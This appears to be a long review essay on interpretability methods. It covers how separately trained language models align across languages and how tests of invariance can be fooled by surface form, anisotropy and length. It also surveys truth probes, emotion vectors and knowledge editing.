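A model trained on several languages might learn to connect them because it stores them in one network. To exclude this possibility, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues compared separate models, each trained on one language, in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (August 2026). Most of the tests used Goldfish, a family of small models with the same design but different training texts, vocabularies and parameters. An audit found that the non-English training text for the main analysis contained at most 0.1% English.

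The researchers applied three increasingly strict standards:

| Standard | What they measured | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | CKA between two models' activations for translated sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 after shuffling the pairs |
| Construction | How often a rotation of one model's activations picks out the right translation in another | 88.7% | 0.2% without rotation |
| Causation | How often copied activations for a country make its capital more probable | 66–85% | About 50% for random activations, 76–98% for the receiving model's own |

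For the construction test, they looked for a rotation *W* that brings one model's activations *X* as close as possible to another's, *Y*, for the same sentences:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I.

The condition allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. They fitted *W* on 80% of the sentence pairs and tested it on the rest. The pairs give the procedure information about translation that neither model has. But a rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can line up two sets of points only if they already have nearly the same shape. More flexible transformations found the right translation less often, about 81% of the time.

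In the causal test, the English model might read "The capital of France is" while the German model reads the German for "The capital of Japan is". The researchers rotate the English model's activations at "France" and use them to replace the German model's activations at "Japan". The test succeeds if "Paris" becomes more probable. Since every prompt is about capitals, activations that represented only the general topic would not reliably produce this result.

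This measure counts even a small rise in the probability of "Paris" as a success, so a patch that Zhou and colleagues describe as flipping the German model's prediction may leave "Tokyo" as the most likely answer. They also chose the layer at which to start the patch separately for each language, using whichever worked best. In a further check, they held that layer fixed and added six other kinds of fact. Rotated English activations did better than random ones on all seven kinds, but the difference was clear on only four.

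Without rotation, the English activations did worse than random ones. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports the opposite for the same family of models: activations from one model steered another's predictions sensibly without any learned alignment. It is hard to see why separately trained networks would use the same coordinates, unless perhaps they started training from the same random values. The rotated activations are therefore safer evidence for convergence.

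### Why separate models might converge

The models in these experiments share no parameters and almost no English, so their similarity must come from their design or their training texts. Shared design is not the main reason, since five larger models from different research groups also had an average CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled pairs. The similarity likely comes from something that texts in different languages have in common.

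Models trained on different languages may converge because their training texts describe the same world. Ice is cold and melts in every country, so words for ice will tend to appear near words for cold and water. The texts may also be alike because human cultures have much in common. People in most societies have parents, hold weddings and trade with one another. But another possible reason is that websites in many languages discuss the same films and software, and some of them are translations. If this is what aligns the models, their convergence may be better evidence about what is on the internet than about how people or models divide the world into concepts.

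Related languages aligned better in the Goldfish models, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Difference in syntax was the best single predictor of alignment. The physical world alone would not produce this pattern, so grammar probably contributes. Similar cultures and websites could also contribute, since countries with related languages often share them.

Brain recordings offer a comparison that doesn't depend on web text in the same way. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used scans of English, Chinese and French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own languages. They learned to predict English listeners' brain activity from an English model's activations, and the same predictions worked for the Chinese and French listeners. They suggest that people and models converge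 because communities live in a shared world and have similar needs and social structures. However, their evidence comes from one children's book in professional translation, which would tend to reduce differences between languages. The resemblance between their single-language models was also modest, with a correlation after rotation that averaged only 0.115 above that for untrained models.

To test whether alignment comes from similar corpora or from general structure in language or the world, researchers could train English and Japanese models on different subjects, such as law and cookery, and compare them with pairs trained on the same subject. If alignment depended mainly on matching subjects, the similarity of the corpora would be the better explanation. The case for general structure would be stronger if the models still aligned when their subjects differed.

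### Shared does not mean neutral

Even if the shared representation isn't English, it may not be neutral between languages. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tests whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. The study's 40 models had the same design and training method. Some learned only English, and others also learned one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and German.

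For each pair of models, the researchers used 3,000 common English words to find the rotation that best aligned the two models. They then placed 1,000 other English concepts on 50 scales, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. Two English-only models trained from different random starting values will differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers subtracted the average size of that difference. The bilingual and English-only models still differed in all 32 comparisons. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where other studies also find the most sharing between languages.

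A bilingual model must get either less English than an English-only model or more training overall, so Mukherjee and colleagues ran the comparison both ways. With the same amount of English, the median excess difference was 0.16, or 0.18 if the models were trained on different English documents. With the same total training, which gave the bilingual model half as much English, the figures were 0.53 and 0.32. Less English may explain part of these larger differences, but it cannot explain the smaller ones. Extra training might contribute to the smaller ones, and comparing English-only models trained for the two lengths of time would help measure how much.

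The study trained only one model for each bilingual condition, and it did not test whether the differences affect what the models write. If the differences hold up in larger models, they complicate the use of translation as a test. Brides in China have traditionally worn red, so "wedding dress" and its usual Chinese translation may have different associations. A bilingual model could respond to both the same way because it has blended those associations. A researcher would count this as invariance even though the model had lost a difference between the languages.

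## Invariance without a concept

A bilingual model that has blended two traditions of wedding dress still represents some kind of wedding dress, but a representation can also pass a translation test without tracking the supposed concept at all. It may instead track part of the surface form, or some other property of the text, that survives translation. The representation may be too crude to change when the meaning does, or the similarity measure may give almost any two texts a high score. A control that detects one of these problems often doesn't detect the others.

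### Names, numerals and shared spellings

Names, capital letters, numerals and punctuation often stay the same in translation. A unit labelled "place names" may fire at "Paris" in English, French and German only because all three languages capitalise it. German is a good control because it capitalises every noun, so a capital-letter detector would also fire at "Hund" (dog) in the middle of a sentence.

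When *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) measures how many tokens two languages share, it leaves out tokens that consist only of punctuation or spaces, because they would otherwise dominate the result. Shared spelling can also lead a model to represent unrelated words similarly. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) varied which tokens two languages had in common and found this effect in models for some languages when the shared tokens differed in meaning. For example, the German word "Gift" means poison, so a unit for presents should respond to the English "gift" but not to the German word, whereas a unit that tracks spelling may respond to both.

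In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) measured how much such remnants matter in NLLB-200, a Meta translation model. The study uses 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a set of basic words such as "water" and "night" that languages rarely borrow. Mathewson put each language's word into the same English sentence, "I saw a ___ near the river", and averaged the cosine similarity over all language pairs. The table gives results for 39 languages.

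| Words | Average similarity | Similarity of spelling |
|---|---|---|
| 60 modern words, such as "coffee" and "radio" | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| All 101 basic words | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| The 52 concrete nouns among the basic words | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 60 other nouns, such as "hammer" and "basket" | 0.78 | 0.13 |

Many languages borrowed the word for coffee, so its spelling varies less than that of the word for water. In the first two rows, this could make the model seem to have a more universal concept of coffee than of water. The modern words lose their advantage in the last row, which replaces them with nouns that are not loanwords.

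The basic nouns still score higher than the other nouns, 0.83 against 0.78, although their spellings are no more alike. This difference disappeared once Mathewson accounted for the number of tokens. The basic nouns are shorter, and the model splits them into 1.73 tokens on average, compared with 2.21 for the others. The higher score therefore does not show that people everywhere share the basic concepts more fully.

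Among the basic words, spelling accounted for only about 1% of the variation between concepts. Mathewson also tested the words without the English sentence, subtracted each language's average vector, and compared only languages with different scripts. Different concepts were then 2.6 times as far apart as translations of the same concept. When the concept labels were shuffled at random, the ratio was about 1. This is good evidence that something besides spelling connects the translations, but it may be a learned list of translations, since Meta trained the model to translate.

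### Topic, tone and genre

A translated complaint about a hotel is still a complaint and still about a hotel. If most of a researcher's examples of anger are complaints, a feature that detects complaints will look like an anger feature in every language.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied this problem with artificial sentences whose sentiment, subject area, tense and grammatical voice they controlled. They could, for instance, make positive sentences more likely to be about science, then check whether a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on the sentences had isolated positivity or mixed it with science. Most methods got worse once the correlation exceeded 0.5. Translating the sentences would not have separated the two properties, because a cheerful sentence about science is still cheerful and still about science in French. Separating them requires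 gloomy sentences about science or cheerful ones about other subjects.

Reasoning is a harder case, because nobody can easily generate reasoning that lacks the usual style of reasoning. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with ordinary web text, and choosing the features that fire more on the first. But worked solutions also contain many words like "wait", "let's" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the words. They published the work at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

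The study covers 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text and found the words that activated each feature most. They then inserted a few of these words into ordinary text, at the start, at intervals, in place of other words, or together with the words that usually precede them. A feature that tracks reasoning should barely respond, since adding a word like "wait" to ordinary text doesn't turn it into reasoning.

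| Model and layer, mathematics dataset | Large rise | Medium rise | Small rise | No clear rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |

The inserted words activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Those figures include small rises in activation, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest effect that any method of inserting the words produced. A feature that does track reasoning might still respond a little to "let us suppose", since that phrase usually begins an argument. Large rises are harder to explain this way, and they occurred in 23% to 66% of the features in the main results.

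Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that the inserted words had not activated. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the texts that activated each feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

1. Text without reasoning that fits the guess. It counted if it raised the feature to more than half of its highest value on the original reasoning.
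2. A paraphrase of the original reasoning in a different style. It counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that value.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each. One of its texts without reasoning began, "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given". None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the verdict was high-confidence for 236 of them.

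The paraphrases matter most for the inference from invariance. Translators and cautious paraphrasers would normally keep "Let's break this down" in some form, so a feature that responds to that style could pass many tests in many languages. It would fail only when someone rewrites the reasoning without the style, which makes one such paraphrase better evidence than ten translations that keep the style.

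Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose that the activations **h** are a sum of a cue in one direction and the reasoning itself, which varies from text to text and is spread over many other directions. In their simplified model, the autoencoder chooses a list of feature values **z** to minimise

‖**h** − W**z**‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where the columns of W are the directions, all at right angles, and the second term keeps the list short. The solution moves every value towards zero by λ/2 and deletes any value smaller than that. Let the cue have strength 0.5, let the reasoning have strength 1 spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each, and let λ/2 be 0.3. The cue survives with a value of 0.2. Nearly all of the reasoning disappears, although it was twice as strong as the cue.

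This argument also limits what the experiments can show. If reasoning is spread over many features, every single feature could fail even though the model represents reasoning, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The second test is also very demanding, because a capable model gets ten rounds to find a few failures, and most labels might fail it. It would help to run the same procedure on a feature with an uncontroversial label, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and see how often it fails. But the results are strong evidence against labelling a feature "reasoning" only because it fires on worked solutions, even in many languages.

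### Representations that miss the difference

A representation may also stay the same because it is too crude to reflect what changed. An old way to represent a sentence is to average one fixed vector per word. *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) points out that any reordering of the words then gives an identical vector. The average is the same for "Yesterday the dog slept" and "The dog slept yesterday", but also for "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog".

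Negation causes a similar problem. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares how far negating a sentence moves its vector with how far a slight change that doesn't negate it does. With FastText, an older method based on word vectors, the negated sentences were closer to the originals than the slightly altered ones.

In 2019 researchers released PAWS, a dataset designed to catch systems that compare sentences by their words. The sentences in each pair share almost all their words, but only some pairs are paraphrases. "The train from Lyon to Paris was late" and "The train from Paris to Lyon was late" would be a pair with different meanings. Current models are far better than the systems of 2019, but *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) found that the old weakness persists when researchers compare separate vectors for the two sentences.

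Deng used a version of the dataset in which paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs have equal word overlap. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| What Deng compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Two separate vectors from a typical embedding model | 0.55–0.65 |
| Two separate vectors from a language model, read by a trained linear probe | 0.47–0.57 |
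| Activations after a language model read both sentences together | 0.90–0.96 |
| The same, with the second sentence exchanged for another | About 0.5 |

The last two rows show that language models can tell these pairs apart when they read both sentences, so similar vectors don't mean that the model ignores word order. The separate vectors also contain some of this information, though simple measures such as cosine similarity barely detect it. More flexible classifiers recovered part of it, with scores of 0.68 to 0.87, after training on 49,000 pairs.

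That is a problem for translation tests, because they nearly always process the two texts separately. LaBSE, the filter that accepted faulty Serbian paraphrases, also compares a separate vector for each text.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared representations of an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that keeps most of the original's words but changes the meaning. A representation passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, shared words caused failures at every depth. Models trained specifically to produce sentence vectors did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name, but struggled when it changed a colour or who did what to whom.

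Failures were most common around the middle of the network. This complicates the research on shared features, because translations also overlap most in the middle layers, and part of that overlap could arise because those layers are poor at fine distinctions. This can't explain all of the overlap, since translations share many more features there than unrelated texts do. A baseline that reverses one detail, like the sentence about the rejected budget, would show how much it explains.

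### Scores that are high for any two texts

Apparent invariance may come from the similarity measure rather than the representation. In most language models, all activation vectors share a large component, which researchers call *anisotropy*. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, although they share only the first number. If that number is 10 for every text, it carries no information about any of them. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of zero.

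Real models come close to this example. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examines 21 models at the layers where languages seemed to share the most. Random pairs of activations had average similarities from 0.86 to 0.99. In some of these models, a translation that scores 0.95 is less similar to the original than a random text would be on average.

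The simplest remedy is to subtract a baseline. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) subtracts the average similarity of all sentence pairs from that of translation pairs. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) subtracts the similarity of unrelated questions, which is above 0.90 in several Qwen models.

Other measures fail in ways that a baseline does not fix. Holmström and colleagues tested one that keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variation in the activations, then calculates how often a token looks as if it came from another language. For Qwen3 8B, this left two directions out of thousands, and the model scored 0.90, which suggests that it hardly separates languages. But a probe on the discarded directions could still identify the language at least 96% of the time, so the measure had removed the information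 about language before comparing the languages.

Length can also raise the score. Researchers often average the activations over a text's tokens, which cancels much of what is particular to each token and leaves the common component. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that for two unrelated texts of *m* and *n* tokens the expected similarity is about

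1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)),

where ρ compares the variation between tokens with the strength of the common component. In their simulation with random vectors, ρ is about 41. Two texts of 10 tokens each would then score about 0.20, and two texts of 100 tokens about 0.71, though neither pair has any meaning to share. In a real model, Mistral 7B, the ratio of the two texts' lengths explained 23% of the variation in similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

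Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA instead, because length barely affected it. They report a CKA of 0.9997 between English and French in Mistral, but they calculated it at tokens spelled the same in both languages. These are likely to be names, numerals and punctuation, which a test of meaning should exclude. Holmström and colleagues found that CKA varied little between models (0.58 to 0.73) and did not predict how well a model transfers a skill from English to other languages. They prefer a measure based on how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. Its correlation with transfer was 0.90, although the 21 models come from only five families.

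The choice of token also matters. Karne read only the last token instead of averaging, even though the last token is often a full stop. Rizwan and colleagues found that averages over all tokens usually separated paraphrases from distractors better than the last token did, so avoiding averages is not a general solution. Reporting both results is safer, with a baseline of unrelated texts of the same length.

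### Changing the meaning and keeping the words

To test discrimination, a researcher can hold the text almost constant and change what it means. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic used this test on representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they asked the model for 1,200 short stories about characters who feel it. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral conversations, but they think some accidental features of the stories probably remain in the vectors.

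One test sentence was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Tylenol is a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, X ranged from 500 to 16,000. The researchers measured the model's emotion vectors at the colon just before its reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that as the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors follow the meaning of the prompt and not its words or numbers as such.

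The sentence contains no word for fear, and its words about medicine and pain are the same at every dose. A detector for those words, for health as a topic or for the layout of a conversation should therefore not change with the dose. A component common to all activations should not change either, so the rise in "afraid" must depend on the number.

The "afraid" vector could still be tracking the size of the number. To rule this out, a researcher needs a sentence in which a larger number is better news, such as how many months of savings someone has left. The vector's activation should then fall as the number rises. The model may also be responding to the string "16,000 mg" because it appeared often in training texts about overdoses. Or the vector might track danger, or the urgent warning the model is about to write, since danger, fear and warnings all increase with the dose. Researchers could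 separate these with stories about a man terrified of a harmless spider or a sleepwalker on the edge of a roof.

A replication gives further reason to rely on tests like this one. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built the same 171 vectors in Gemma 2 27B and found a similar arrangement, with pleasant emotions far from unpleasant ones. An emotion's position along this axis correlated with human ratings at 0.72. But the correlation was already 0.48 in the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before it processes any context. A humanlike arrangement of emotions is therefore weak evidence that the model understands a situation, whereas the response to a dose depends on context.

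Hollowell also found that at least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens that do not express a concept. When a document contained the name of the emotion, the vector's activation peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors may detect something accidental, or the model may gather the emotional content of a passage at its punctuation, as earlier research found for sentiment. The position of the peak fits both explanations, and Hollowell did not repeat the dose test.

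Researchers could combine the dose test with paraphrase and translation. "I took 32 tablets of 500 mg tonight" describes the same 16,000 milligrams without the number 16,000, so it should raise the "afraid" vector about as much, and so should its Russian translation. "I took 32 tablets of 500 mg over the past month" contains the same numbers but describes about one tablet a day, so it should leave the vector low in both languages.

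## Facts and truth under rewording and translation

A model might complete "The Akita comes from" with "Japan" because it has stored that sentence, or because it has stored where the breed comes from. Storing the fact should also help it with "Breeders in Japan developed the Akita" or a Russian translation, where storing the sentence would help little. The model should also respond differently to "The Akita comes from Norway", which is false though only one word has changed.

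To look for facts inside a model, researchers train a *truth probe* on the activations for statements labelled true or false. They usually score it by AUC ("area under the curve"), which Deng also used for paraphrases. Here, AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

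### Truth probes on unfamiliar text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether a statement's truth can still be read from a model when the statement's surface form changes. They probed ten open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in three ways. They used a linear probe and a small neural network, and they also asked the model whether a statement was correct and read off the probability of each answer. The statements ranged from simple sentences about cities and animals to exam questions paired with right or wrong answers.

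The researchers added up to five typos to each statement, inserted stray punctuation marks, or rearranged the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated the statements and used a translation program to put them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they calculated its *perplexity*,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where *N* is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gives each token *uᵢ*. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

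On the original simple statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. Typos, punctuation and odd word order raised perplexity, and AUC fell roughly in proportion. Translation also lowered AUC, though it hardly changed perplexity. On exam questions, AUC fell about as fast for questions the model had answered correctly as for the whole set. Haller and colleagues conclude that models distinguish true statements from false ones by superficial resemblance to their training text.

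They trained a new probe on each changed version of the statements, such as the French translation. If a probe trained on clean English fails on French, the model may still separate true French statements from false ones, but along a different direction. A probe trained on the French statements could find that direction.

| Probe trained on the original wording | Probe retrained on the new wording | Likely conclusion |
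|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model represents truth similarly in both |
| Fails | Works | Truth is readable in both, but in different ways |
| Fails | Fails | This kind of probe cannot read truth in the new wording |

A retrained probe's failure is therefore more serious than the original probe's, but success after retraining is weaker evidence of invariance.

### Why negation is a harder test

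Haller and colleagues list negation among the changes that preserve meaning, although it turns a true statement into a false one. Their retrained probes separated true from false as well on negated statements as on the originals, which they take to mean that the model's representation of truth is robust to negation.

A probe retrained on negated statements can score as well as before even if the layer doesn't represent truth. Suppose the layer registers only whether a breed and a country go together. "Akita" and "Japan" go together in both "The Akita comes from Japan" and "The Akita does not come from Japan". The retrained probe would learn that a matching pair now makes the statement false, and its score would not drop.

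A probe trained only on affirmative statements would expose this by classifying negated ones backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann found, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, that an earlier kind of truth probe failed on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the failure depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

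So the early layers seem to represent something like the matching of cities with countries, and the model computes truth in later layers. Haller and colleagues took their activations from this model's middle and late layers, so their probes may well have detected truth, but the scores they got after retraining can't confirm it. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions generalised poorly to statements that require several steps of counting or arithmetic.

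### Is the knowledge brittle, or the test?

Translation errors could also have lowered the AUC in the study by Haller and colleagues. A translation program sometimes turns a true statement into a false one, and a probe that correctly classifies the translation as false is then scored as wrong. This might explain why translation lowered the AUC without raising perplexity. However, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, judge machine translation good enough for extending truthfulness benchmarks to new languages, so translation errors may not explain the whole drop.

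Perplexity may measure difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. A typo in "Akita" makes the sentence rarer, but it also removes some of the information that identifies the breed. Haller and colleagues checked perplexity against word sequences in one model family's training data and found that high-perplexity versions contained rarer sequences. This check can't separate the two explanations, because typos make text both rarer and harder to read. Recognising a misspelt word may also take the model more layers, but the researchers kept the layer that had worked best on the clean text.

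The results for the largest model give another reason for doubt. On the simple statements, the neural-network probe deteriorated much faster for Llama 3.1 70B than for the 8B model, but the 70B model's own true-or-false judgements deteriorated more slowly than the 8B model's. If the larger model's knowledge were more brittle, its judgements should have deteriorated faster too. Perhaps the probe had trouble with the larger model's longer activation vectors. For Gemma 3 4B, the probe's AUC hardly fell, but this suggests robustness only if the probe worked well to begin with.

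None of the changes was an ordinary paraphrase, which Haller and colleagues considered too difficult to automate reliably. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested rewrites that were closer to ordinary paraphrases. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial styles. They trained a probe on the textbook style and tested it on the others, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

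| What changed | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Source of questions: a general exam benchmark | 0.12 |
| Source of questions: an Indian medical entrance exam | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues describe the probe as largely robust to style, which overstates the result a little. Its AUC on textbook text was 0.775, or 0.275 above chance, so a fall of 0.10 removes about a third of its advantage over chance. Training on all four styles recovered most of this loss, which suggests that much of the problem was the probe's narrow training. The probe's AUC fell further on the Indian exam, and rewriting the questions in the format of the original exam made no difference, so layout was not the cause. The researchers suspect the cause was how the exam's wrong answers were written. The probe also tended to reject true sentences that contained a negation.

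### Truth directions that generalise

Some probes do carry over to very different statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a well-known 2023 result by Marks and Tegmark, who trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. The probes were 97% accurate, whereas a classifier that saw only the wording got 49%. True sentences about numbers and true sentences about Spanish have no obvious surface form in common.

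The probes had to be trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. When trained only on "larger than" statements, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model was 55% accurate. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned something like "the bigger number comes first", which is the case in true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements. This shortcut can't separate true statements from false ones when the training data includes both kinds.

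Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, remove shortcuts more systematically. They add the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's own answers, and train the probe to detect whether the added word is right. The word is right if "True" follows a right answer or "False" follows a wrong one, so the answer's length and style don't help the probe. On two question sets not used in training, these probes had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.74 and beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. On new questions from the training dataset, however, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, probably because they could exploit that dataset's quirks.

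A very high score on familiar questions can be a warning sign. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" with an AUC above 0.999 in models trained on wrong answers. Rewording the questions, even just by substituting individual words, lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.59, so the direction depended heavily on phrasing.

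### Facts that a model can reach in only one language

A model that answers a question in English but not in Arabic may lack the fact in Arabic, or may have it and fail to use it. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities using 1,500 claims in eight languages and eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It measured how well each model's own verdict and a linear probe separated true claims from false ones.

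| Average AUC | English | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| A probe on its activations | 0.935 | 0.910 |

The probe also did worse outside English, which accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between the verdicts in English and those in other languages. The rest is because the models make less use of the information the probe detects. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's verdicts in Arabic had an AUC of 0.523, little better than guessing, while the probe reached 0.871.

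Ahmad and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an invented example. The activations for true claims in English are (2, 1) and (2, −1), those for false claims are (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the model's output depends only on the first number. In Arabic, the true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and the false ones are at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates true from false perfectly in Arabic, but the output doesn't depend on it. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and then rotating by ninety degrees moves every claim to its English position. For example, the subtraction takes (4, 7) to (−1, 2), and the rotation takes that to (2, 1).

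The researchers fitted a shift and rotation like this for each language, using translated claims without their truth labels, and applied it inside the models at up to three layers. The small Llama model's AUC in Arabic rose to 0.841. When they scrambled the translation pairs before fitting the rotation, performance fell well below that of the untouched models, so the improvement depended on matching meanings. This is better evidence than the probe alone, because the model's own output now uses the information. Truth in these models is closer to equivariant than invariant. But the method didn't always work, and for DeepSeek 67B in Arabic, AUC rose only from 0.642 to 0.658. Also, the false claims were made by substituting a wrong name or object into true ones, so a model could do well on them just by matching things that go together.

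In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues ask whether a model that gets a two-step question wrong lacks the facts or can't access them. When asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, Qwen2.5 7B goes from Faris to the United States to Washington. In Italian, it goes from Faris to Canada to Toronto. Sun and colleagues found that the same neurons represented the United States in several languages. When they amplified these neurons and suppressed those for Canada, the model answered "Washington" in Italian. They conclude that the languages share the knowledge, but attention heads direct the model to the wrong part of it.

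The amplification supplies the answer to the first step, so it shows that the model can get from the United States to Washington in Italian, but not that it could have reached Faris's citizenship in Italian. The wrong country doesn't explain the whole mistake either, since the capital of Canada is Ottawa.

Sun and colleagues also retrained only the 40 attention heads that mattered most, using 2,000 Japanese questions. Accuracy rose from 10% to 20% in Japanese and by smaller amounts in the other seven languages, as one would expect if the languages share a mechanism. But retraining the 100 least important heads also raised Japanese accuracy to 17%, so much of the gain did not depend on choosing the most important heads. The model's accuracy in English was only 23% before retraining, so for most of these questions there was no correct English answer to explain.

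Neither study could check what text the models had been trained on. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model trained on English and continued training it on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. For a fact about where Albert Einstein died, they would delete every Persian sentence that mentions Einstein. The model then chose among five similar answers for each fact, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

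| Persian text used in training | Facts known in English that the model also got right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All mentions of the subjects removed | 39.9% |
| Subjects' names put back in uninformative sentences | 35.6% |
| Complete | 59.7% |
| Complete except for a similar amount of unrelated text | 61.6% |

A little knowledge transferred from English to Persian, more often for subjects that the English text mentioned frequently. The model had these facts, since it answered correctly in English, but it mostly could not retrieve them when asked in Persian.

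However, the deletions also removed the Persian names. A model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script may not know whom the question is about, and as discussed earlier, a failure for this reason may not count against a concept. Putting the names back in uninformative sentences was meant to help, but such sentences don't show which person a name refers to. A better control would add sentences that give only the English equivalent of each name. If accuracy then rose close to the level reached with the complete text, the names would have been the obstacle.

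### Changing a fact

Researchers can also test how general a stored fact is by changing it and seeing what else changes. *Knowledge editing* alters a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question. For example, a researcher might edit a model to say that the Akita comes from Norway. The edit should also change the model's answers to paraphrases and translations of the question if the model had stored a fact, but not if it had stored only a sentence. In either case, it should not change what the model says about the origins of other dogs.

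In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced two scores of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*:

paraphrase score = share of rewordings for which P(new answer) > P(old answer)

neighbourhood score = share of neighbouring prompts for which P(old answer) > P(new answer)

A neighbouring prompt asks about a different subject with the same original answer, such as the Shiba Inu, another Japanese breed. The paraphrase score measures invariance and the neighbourhood score measures discrimination, so they are informative only together. An edit that makes "Norway" more likely everywhere gets a perfect paraphrase score but a very low neighbourhood score, while an edit that affects only one exact sentence gets the opposite scores.

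An edit that passes both tests might still just attach "Norway" to the word "Akita", so that the model also outputs "Norway" when asked where Akitas are most popular. To detect this, researchers need to ask other questions about the breed, including some whose answers should change and some whose answers should not.

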